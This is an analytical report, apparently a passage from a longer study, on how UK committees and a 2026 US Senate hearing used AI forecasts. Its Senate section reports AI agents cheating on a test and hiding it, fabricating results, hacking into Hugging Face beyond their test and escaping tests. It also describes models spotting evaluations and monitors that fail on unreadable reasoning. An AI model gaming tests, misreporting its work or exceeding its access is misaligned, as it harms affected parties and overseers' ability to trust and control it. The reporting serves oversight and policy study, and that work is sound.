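GDPval covers many occupations, so it is more relevant than METR's mostly software tasks to a committee interested in society as a whole. OpenAI designed the test and sells one of the models tested, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at first, which makes it less likely that the test was rigged. The committee couldn't have extended the trend over ten years, because the score can't go above 100%. A model that writes one good report from a clear brief may also still be unable to do the job of the person who usually writes it. Members had no time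 left to ask about these points.

### The session with LawZero

On 14 January 2026 Lord Alton said members had heard a lot about the dangers and now wanted to know about solutions. One witness was Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to build safer AI systems. Serban warned that current systems could have catastrophic consequences, including loss of life, if nobody checked them. This warning was at least as serious as much of what Yampolskiy had said, and members could naturally have asked how likely such consequences were and when they might happen.

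Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who later became chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, opened its questioning by asking whether safeguards would take human rights into account and whether voluntary international standards were good enough. Serban replied with four kinds of risk, without giving dates or probabilities: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as deception, leaks of private data, and unhealthy emotional bonds between people and AI.

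Swayne's question had also changed. He now asked what should be in place to assess a model's harms after its release, and how reliable such checks could be when nobody fully understands the models. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who advises companies on responsible AI, made two suggestions that the committee could use whether human-level AI was two or fifty years away: AI should always identify itself, and company boards should include specialists.

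Firth-Butterfield also said that most of the general-purpose models had "up to 60% hallucinations", meaning false statements presented as fact, and that the rate did not fall as models improved. She gave no source. "Up to" describes the worst case, and the rate depends heavily on which questions a tester asks. To show that the rate did not fall, she would have needed results for successive models on the same test.

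### Questioning the AI race

In announcing its first session, held on 14 April 2026, the Business and Trade Committee asked where the UK stood in the "global race" to develop and regulate frontier AI. Sarah Edwards, the Labour MP in the chair, asked Neil Lawrence of Cambridge and Dame Wendy Hall of Southampton what this race looked like and how they saw it unfolding. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records their objections.

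Lawrence said the word "race" implied "only one winner" and drew attention away from problems in health, social care and education that British businesses could help to solve. Hall agreed, and blamed the press and the AI companies for the idea of a race. In the written evidence *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, Kolade also argued against treating AI simply as a technology race. Edwards summed up by saying, "We do not think we are in a race".

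Edwards's question covered both how Britain compared with other countries and how fast AI was advancing. Lawrence and Hall had good reasons to reject ranking countries, but the speed of AI matters to workers even if no country is racing. After members stopped describing AI as a race, they didn't ask for any measurement of progress.

Hall raised the subject herself. She believed there was still time to prepare because AI, including its effect on jobs, was "not moving as quickly as they tell us". Her evidence was that AI companies need to make money and have exaggerated before. OpenAI had called a model too dangerous to release in 2019, and Anthropic had just said the same about Mythos. That is a good reason to check companies' claims, but it doesn't show that progress is slow. That same month, the AI Security Institute, which Hall called the best of its kind in the world, found that Mythos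 was the first model able to break into its smaller test network. METR's time horizons were also still rising fast.

Lawrence compared the public mood since ChatGPT to the film *Life of Brian*, in which anxious people follow any confident prophet. He wanted more attention for people who admit that several outcomes are possible. Yet he predicted that the next decade's advances would come more from software that coordinates AI agents than from the models themselves. Hall said that AI would never be 100% accurate. Neither gave a probability, and members questioned these predictions no more than Congress had questioned those of company executives.

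The session's one trend comparison was about computing power. Lawrence called the government's AI action plan "minimal", because the extra computing power it promised was only about three times what better processors would provide anyway. He was presumably referring to the plan's target of expanding public AI hardware twentyfold by 2030, which the Business and Trade Committee mentions on its inquiry page. If the expansion takes five years, his comparison implies that processors improve about

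20 / 3 ≈ 6.7-fold

60 months / log₂(6.7) ≈ 22 months per doubling

This is close to Moore's law, so his estimate is reasonable. Epoch AI's data would have made the plan look even smaller, because at 4.6-fold a year the largest training runs would grow about 2,000-fold in the same five years. Britain doesn't have to match that rate, since public computers mainly serve researchers who don't need to train the world's largest models. But members could have used the rate to ask what researchers would no longer be able to do.

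### Ministers on the future

The committee had changed its framing by the last session, on 8 July 2026, writing in its notice that AI was advancing "far faster than Britain is adopting it". The chair, Liam Byrne, asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, how the country's approach should change over the rest of the parliament. Narayan preferred to focus on "a diagnosis of the present, rather than on a forecast of the future", according to the Business and Trade Committee transcript.

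Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, quoted *AI Scenarios 2030*, a forecast from Narayan's own department. It set out five possible futures and warned of "potentially even existential harms" if the government did not intervene. Narayan replied that this was "a pretty low-probability scenario" but that he took it seriously because the harm would be so great. Maynard then asked what comfort the minister could give the country. He did not ask what "pretty low" meant, although a 1% chance and a 10% chance could justify very different spending.

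Justin Madders, a Labour MP, then asked whether the department favoured one of the five scenarios, and whether its choice would affect how it regulated. Blair McDougall, the small business minister, talked about investment and left the question of AI regulation to Narayan. Before Narayan could answer, Madders moved on to a question about workers' pay. The committee never found out whether the government had decided what to do in each scenario, as it would need to for the scenarios to be useful in planning.

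Narayan brought the session's main trend figure. In 2023, he said, the AI sector took about 180 days to add $1 billion of revenue, and now it took less than two. That is at least a 90-fold increase in about three years:

36 months / log₂(90) ≈ 5.5 months per doubling

He gave no source and didn't define the sector. "Add" could mean either earning $1 billion or raising annual revenue by that amount. Either way, the figure shows that customers are paying much more for AI, but it doesn't measure what AI can do or how many jobs it will replace. He didn't cite the report on capability trends that the AI Security Institute, which his department is responsible for, had published seven months earlier.

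Narayan contrasted this growth with national data, which showed no net job losses in the UK and no clear pattern by age, sex or region. He said that in theory the most exposed jobs were well-paid, white-collar ones, many of them held by women, but admitted there was no good evidence yet of actual effects. This is a fair summary of weak evidence, and it supports Hall's view on jobs better than her own evidence did, though employment figures can only show the effects of earlier models.

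The government aims to have trained 10 million people in AI skills by 2030. McDougall said that if each became 1% more productive, the economy would gain about £7.5 billion, or £750 for each person trained. The sum is plausible, but he gave no evidence for the 1%, and METR's productivity trial had shown that users can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

### What reached the committees' reports

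The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. By October the business committee had been renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a longer investigation. Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November and drew on the workforce sessions. The table compares the forecasts with the human rights report's summary and the opening pages of *Guardrails for growth*.

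| Forecast or trend | Who brought it | What the committee wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, with 90% confidence | Yampolskiy | No date or probability; governments "risk being left behind" |
| Superintelligence soon afterwards, so ban its development | Yampolskiy | Ban the most dangerous uses of AI |
| AI's rising scores on professional tasks | Mollick, from OpenAI | No figures; the technology is developing fast |
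| AI is moving more slowly than companies say | Hall | Frontier AI is advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks |
| Existential harm has a "pretty low" probability | Narayan | No probability; risks including loss of control may outpace safeguards |
| AI adds 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth | OECD, through a government paper | The full range, but only the top of it in pounds |

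The human rights committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator, citing mainly harms already happening, such as sexualised deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners and facial recognition without consent. Its 20 recommendations included legal duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). Parliament could adopt these without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. Sobel, by then the chair, said AI was moving so fast that its impact was "hard to accurately predict" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). This view is closer to Mollick's than to Yampolskiy's.

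*Guardrails for growth* draws more on the workforce sessions, though not on their forecasts. The committee cited Hall's evidence when it said Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, meaning independent checks that AI systems are safe. It also returned to a dispute from July, when Maynard complained that the AI Security Institute couldn't force companies to hand over models before release. Narayan replied that voluntary access had worked better for Britain than legislation had for any other country. The committee praised the institute but listed its lack of legal powers among ten gaps, because companies could withdraw their cooperation.

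The one long-range forecast with numbers in those opening pages is about economic growth. The committee converted the OECD's range into "up to £38 billion" of extra output a year, and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures use the top rate of 1.3 points. They imply an economy of about £2.9 trillion, so the bottom rate gives roughly

0.4% × £2.9 trillion ≈ £12 billion a year

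(1.004¹⁰ − 1) × £2.9 trillion ≈ £120 billion after ten years

The conversion also assumes that people work as many hours as before. Productivity is output per hour, so the economy would grow by less than these figures suggest if AI put many people out of work, a possibility the committee had spent several months asking about.

The government's reply to the human rights report was due in mid-November 2026, and its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister wrote about AI to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs (Burnham (2026), in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

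## The Senate hearing on AI agents, September 2026

On 30 September 2026, two trend researchers testified in person before a US Senate subcommittee: Chris Painter, METR's president, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. Marius Hobbhahn, who helped write Epoch's forecast about training data and now runs Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, also testified. The other witnesses were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. No trend researcher testified at the US hearings on China and jobs or sat on the British panels that looked furthest ahead.

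Senators called the witnesses because AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, in July. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs listed the hearing on its *Rogue AI* (2026) page as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks".

### The weeks before the hearing

OpenAI released a technical report on the breach in late August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR published their own analysis with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Their investigation lasted six days, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

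On 10 September the subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. In a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, he called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) also quotes him citing three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. This personal estimate helped to justify the inquiry, though the breach alone was reason enough. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that by the hearing Hawley doubted AI would go as far as causing human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks.

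Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate requests for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley's letter contained 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). That was the day after the hearing, so senators could not count on having the answers when they questioned the witnesses. Hawley had invited Altman to testify, but he declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before. With nobody from OpenAI there, METR was the closest the subcommittee could get to a first-hand source.

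Some senators may already have heard from one of the investigators. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, invited all his colleagues to a private briefing on 16 September with Cotra, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported the plan a week ahead. The briefing was scheduled for an hour, which would have given each speaker about 20 minutes if they shared it equally, compared with five for an opening statement at a hearing. But a private briefing produces no public transcript, so outsiders can't check a speaker's claims or a senator's later account of them.

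The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that no AI company was due to speak and described the three guests as having no direct stake in how Congress wrote the rules. That description is fair with respect to money, but Tegmark had argued for more caution for years, and Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to Semafor. Senators would have needed other sources to hear the case against a pause.

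### Painter's account of the breach

METR sent the White House a five-year projection in March 2025. Eighteen months later, its president focused on the recent past in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems do. His written statement covered the Hugging Face breach, similar patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents.

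Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports the figures from Painter's testimony. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of this larger effort.

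About 7% of the agents took part, but that isn't the chance that an agent will misbehave in another test. The agents were in contact with each other, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds, and the 700 are statistically closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. Estimating a rate would require knowing about the other tests that companies ran, including those where nothing went wrong.

METR had also compiled a list of 44 cases in which large companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents are never reported, which would make 44 a minimum. Underreporting would also make the count hard to use as a trend, because a rise to 90 cases next year could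 mean that agents are misbehaving more or just that companies are admitting more. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter called for more public disclosure of incidents and of what the leading models can do. A legal duty to report incidents would solve at least part of the counting problem.

Painter's account was the best-supported evidence of the day, because METR's own staff had examined what happened. Its main weakness was that OpenAI controlled their access. Kokotajlo complained to the same senators that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and had only six days on site. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park while the owners refused to discuss the other dinosaur escapes. Two outside experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate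 and the expertise to investigate, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the breach had done so with OpenAI's consent.

### Kokotajlo's 50%

Kokotajlo left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is the text of his five-minute statement. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which were starting to train it to do the whole research process. His team thought the companies could succeed "any year now". He added, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028."

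Few witnesses have given Congress a forecast this clear. Kokotajlo gave a date and a probability, whereas Jack Clark of Anthropic had given the House China committee a date without a probability. Kokotajlo also made clear that the guess was his own. It matched a forecast he had published in August, which gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. His group defines this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

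But Kokotajlo left out a condition of the published forecast. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A few minutes after giving his 50% estimate, Kokotajlo asked the government to slow the companies down, and the estimate would no longer have applied if the Senate had taken that advice.

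Senators also could not know how far his colleagues disagreed with him. The August update shows the disagreement most clearly for an earlier milestone, the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
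| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three team members thought there was at least a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, so "any year now" was a fair summary of the team's view. The 50% figure came from Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest. His date for even odds was 14 months earlier than Halstead's and 26 months earlier than Lifland's.

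The update includes a simple formula that shows what such dates depend on. It uses "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, and assumes that the part of uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here *u* is uplift today, *U* is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's central estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5:

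5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

His overall forecast was six months earlier, perhaps because he expects the doublings to get somewhat faster.

The weakest input is present-day uplift, which METR had already shown programmers misjudge. Kokotajlo took his lower bound of 1.04 from METR's second trial of programmers, although METR thought that trial understated the benefit. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. If the other two inputs stay the same, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04, and about two and a half years earlier, in autumn 2027, with an uplift of 4.

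The group had also been moving its dates. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained why Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's newer time-horizon data led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the date forward by

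4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6 months

The shift was partly a response to measurements and partly a change of mind about what they meant. Kokotajlo fairly called his estimate a "guess", but it is still more useful than most because he published its inputs.

### Hobbhahn's figures from Anthropic

Hobbhahn brought Anthropic's figures on the growth of AI capabilities to the hearing. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, published the same day, Hobbhahn (2026) used two of them to argue that capabilities were outpacing efforts to keep AI under control. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude also now led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

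The coding result looks like a later score on a test that Clark described to the House China committee in 2025. Clark reported a 200% speed-up for Claude Opus 4, which is the same threefold gain, and 400%, or fivefold, for an experienced engineer. If it is the same test, Claude went from well below the engineer's result to about ten times that result in 11 months. But the size of a speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was, and the test used a small model, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its own models 52 times faster.

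The 26% is harder to interpret because it depends on how Anthropic divides its research into pieces and what it counts as "leading" one. The share rose at least 26-fold in a few months, but it can't keep growing at that rate because two more doublings would take it past 100%. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic's staff now hand over far more of their work than they did in the winter, but it doesn't show when they will hand over the rest.

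Hobbhahn also told senators that the leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, according to Liu. "Could" may mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. Two years from the hearing is September 2028, three months before Kokotajlo's period ends, so a senator might easily have thought Hobbhahn was confirming Kokotajlo's forecast.

His recommendations didn't depend on the date. He wanted independent evaluators to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development, better monitoring, and a requirement to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. Apollo Research evaluates models and offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so it could gain from such a law, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. METR's six days at OpenAI are a good argument for wider access.

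Kokotajlo said that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them, so their behaviour in tests would soon provide "almost no evidence" of how they would act elsewhere. He noted that the agents in the Hugging Face breach apparently had reasonable-looking scores on such tests. Hobbhahn agreed that models were getting better at spotting tests. Giving evaluators employee-level access would partly address the problem, because they could also examine how a company trained the model and how its staff use it.

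### How the claims changed in the press

Reporters could draw on the written statements, the spoken statements and the answers to questions. Most of their accounts were accurate, but several numbers and dates changed in the reporting. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) contains the largest changes.

| Subject | What the witness said | Press version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the attack | Painter: about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack | Krishnan: hundreds; LaCasse: about 1,000; 葉: about 1,200 |
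| Future swarms of agents | Kokotajlo: hundreds of times larger *if* companies automate AI research | LaCasse: companies will eventually produce them |
| Automated AI research | Kokotajlo: "any year now" | 葉: superintelligence could arrive at any time |
| Reasoning that humans can't follow | Hobbhahn: "Minus 12 months" | 葉: possible within as little as 12 months |

LaCasse's figure of 1,000 for the attack came from Kokotajlo, who had called the swarm "about a thousand strong". Kokotajlo was probably giving a round number for everyone on the message board. Krishnan's "hundreds" is vaguer but closer to Painter's count of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The difference is small for the general public, but it would matter more to a court deciding what each agent's operator was responsible for.

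The dropped "if" is more serious, because Kokotajlo's larger swarms depended on companies automating their research, which he considered about as likely as not by the end of 2028. Without that condition, a forecast with even odds reads as a certainty. 葉 did report the 50% correctly, next to the sentence about superintelligence arriving at any time, so that article contained both a careful version of Kokotajlo's view and a garbled one.

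In a press account, LaCasse lists what Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose, including incident logs, how much compute they gave to alignment and control research, and information to help outsiders measure and predict capability improvements. In his five-minute statement, Kokotajlo asked only for "transparency" in general, so the list probably comes from his written testimony. The specific requests were the day's most practical ones for trend researchers, who could use the data to measure uplift instead of guessing at it.

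### Hawley and Ohm on liability

Hawley wanted to know who should pay when an agent causes damage. "If you break it, you pay for it", he said, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply apply that doctrine. Ohm replied that people could already sue under state negligence and product-liability law, and that laws against unfair or deceptive practices might also apply. Criminal law was harder to use, because hacking offences usually require proof of intent and legislators wrote them for human offenders.

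This exchange did the most to clarify what Congress could do. Ohm separated civil from criminal cases and proposed strict liability for deaths, physical injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, meaning a company would pay even if it had taken reasonable care. He also suggested letting victims sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Neither proposal depends on forecasting whether automated AI research will arrive in 2027 or 2040, because courts would judge harm that has already happened.

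The forecasts do affect how well liability would work, though. A victim can sue only after someone notices the harm and traces it to an agent. Kokotajlo had warned that misaligned AI systems might go to great lengths to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and succeed. Hobbhahn expected something similar. If they are right, liability will deter companies least when the models are most capable. In the exchanges that Liu and LaCasse describe, no senator asked Ohm about this problem.

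Gaudette's evidence supported a more ordinary view of the danger. He told senators that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, not necessarily creating new ways to attack them. He gave the example of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where a basic precaution was enough to keep out an AI-assisted attacker. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly, and would need help even if AI stopped improving.

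### Peters, Ernst and Gallego on China

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could disadvantage the country if China did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted safeguards but also continued development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", she said. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, also insisted that the US had to stay competitive, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

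In his spoken statement, Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their compute on AI research and development. He suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%, but did not ask for a pause. The rest could go to customers and safety research. If research compute has grown as fast as the largest training runs, about 4.6-fold a year, a fivefold cut would return it to roughly its level a year earlier. The discussion of China was about an all-or-nothing choice, although senators could have debated whether a delay on that scale was worth the risk.

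Trend data could also have shown how much time the US had to spare. Congress had heard in April that Chinese models were about seven months behind on average. Suppose China keeps its present pace and American progress slows to a fraction *r* of its own. China then catches up after

t = 7 / (1 − r) months

A complete American pause would use up the lead in seven months, and progress at half speed would use it up in 14. This assumes that Chinese companies advance independently. To the extent that they learn from American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer. LaCasse reports that Kokotajlo expected limits on American companies to similarly slow China's progress. The seven-month average is too rough to settle the matter, but Peters and Ernst could have used it to discuss more than whether China can be trusted.

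Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned their premise. He found it implausible that a government that severely restricts the internet would "allow AI rogue agents to go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so tightly. This was a useful correction, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear AI it can't control. But Ernst was worried about capability, and a government can police its agents strictly at home while still trying to build the most powerful models. Gallego showed that China might accept some safety rules, but not that it would slow down.

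Kokotajlo had also proposed checking whether American companies really were slowing down by seeing whether the trend lines of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI bent downwards. This would use trend research to test compliance rather than to make predictions. The test would need better data than outsiders have now, since a company could hold back its public models while its internal ones kept improving. A trend can also flatten for reasons other than restraint, such as a shortage of chips.

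### "Minus 12 months"

Gallego also asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could not properly follow. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months". He explained that researchers studying one OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that humans could not fully understand.

Gallego had asked for a forecast, but the short answer he received was an observation, which corrected his assumption that the problem lay in the future. It came with an explanation that senators could check. Few of the dates that members of Congress had heard since 2023 had come with such a correction or explanation.

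The answer is easy to misread without the explanation. Gallego asked about systems communicating, while Hobbhahn described one model's private reasoning, often called its chain of thought. Hobbhahn also said this reasoning was not fully understandable, a much weaker claim than saying the model used a language nobody can read. METR's investigators had evidently understood the OpenAI agents' actions well enough to describe the agents' aims to the Senate. Kokotajlo told the same hearing that the "golden era" of reading models' thoughts "seems to be coming to an end", which suggests that it wasn't quite over. Hobbhahn also recommended keeping reasoning readable, which would make little sense if reading it were already useless.

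Gallego then asked how anyone could monitor such systems. Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution. They could train other models to interpret the reasoning, but he called that "a very brittle solution". This exchange may have been more useful to the subcommittee than the date, because it identified a problem that Congress could fund work on.

### What the liability bill took up

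Hawley had announced his bill the day before the hearing, so the testimony cannot have inspired it. On 1 October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, presented it as the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

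According to 葉, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in three ways. An agent's operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew or should have known their agent could hack. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

Hawley's slogan, "If you break it, you pay for it", describes strict liability, and Krishnan reported that Hawley was pushing for "strict developer liability". The bill as 葉 describes it is milder, because a developer that took reasonable precautions wouldn't have to pay. Ohm's proposal for deaths and serious injuries went further than the bill.

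The bill addressed the incidents but apparently no forecasts. The provisions 葉 lists contain no date, growth rate, compute threshold or reference to automated research, nor any probability of extinction like the one Hawley had quoted to Altman three weeks earlier. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, began with a claim about the present, that AI agents "are hacking into public websites, networks".

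Measurements of capability could still matter under such a law. A prosecutor would have to show that a developer knew or should have known what its agent could do, and could obviously use published test results to show this. Once the AI Security Institute has reported that a model can break into a well-defended network, its developer can hardly claim it didn't know. METR's tests could be used in the same way. Courts would then use the researchers' work as evidence of what a particular model could do on a particular date, which is much easier to establish than a trend.

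Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used the hearing to promote an earlier bill with Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control. Forecasts would be more relevant to this bill, because officials running the programme would need to judge what future models might do. A week after the hearing, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act in the House, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Like Hawley's bill, it dealt with who pays after something goes wrong. IAPP had thought it unlikely that Congress would pass any AI safety law before the November elections.

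### The forecast six weeks later

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast that Kokotajlo had given the Senate.

| Date in 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August | Automated coder | Median November 2027 |
| August | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| 30 September | AI that does the whole research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
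| 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

At the hearing he had given even odds over the next 27 months, but now he and all his co-authors thought it more likely than not within about 14 months. The new post began with the condition he had left out in September, that nobody deliberately slows development.

The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turned this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their figure matches a calculation on a logarithmic scale:

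2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

For METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4. The lower result is no higher than the speed-up the forecasters used for May 2026, so an estimate at the low end of METR's range would have given them little reason to change their dates.

They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how far it had automated its research gave late 2027. Anthropic's figures are probably from the same series as the 26% that Hobbhahn cited. Projecting from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, outside the year in the headline. The group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027, three months after the post.

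These results agree fairly well but are not independent, because most use data about one company, much of it from the company itself. The researchers said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. In August they had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. By November they thought METR's estimate put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

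Kokotajlo truthfully told senators what he believed on 30 September, but within six weeks he had moved his forecast to an earlier date. His group updates its forecasts every few months and publishes the reasons, whereas a hearing record changes only if a witness sends in a correction or a member asks for one. A senator who looks up the hearing in 2027 will find "about 50% chance by end of 2028" with no note of the revision.
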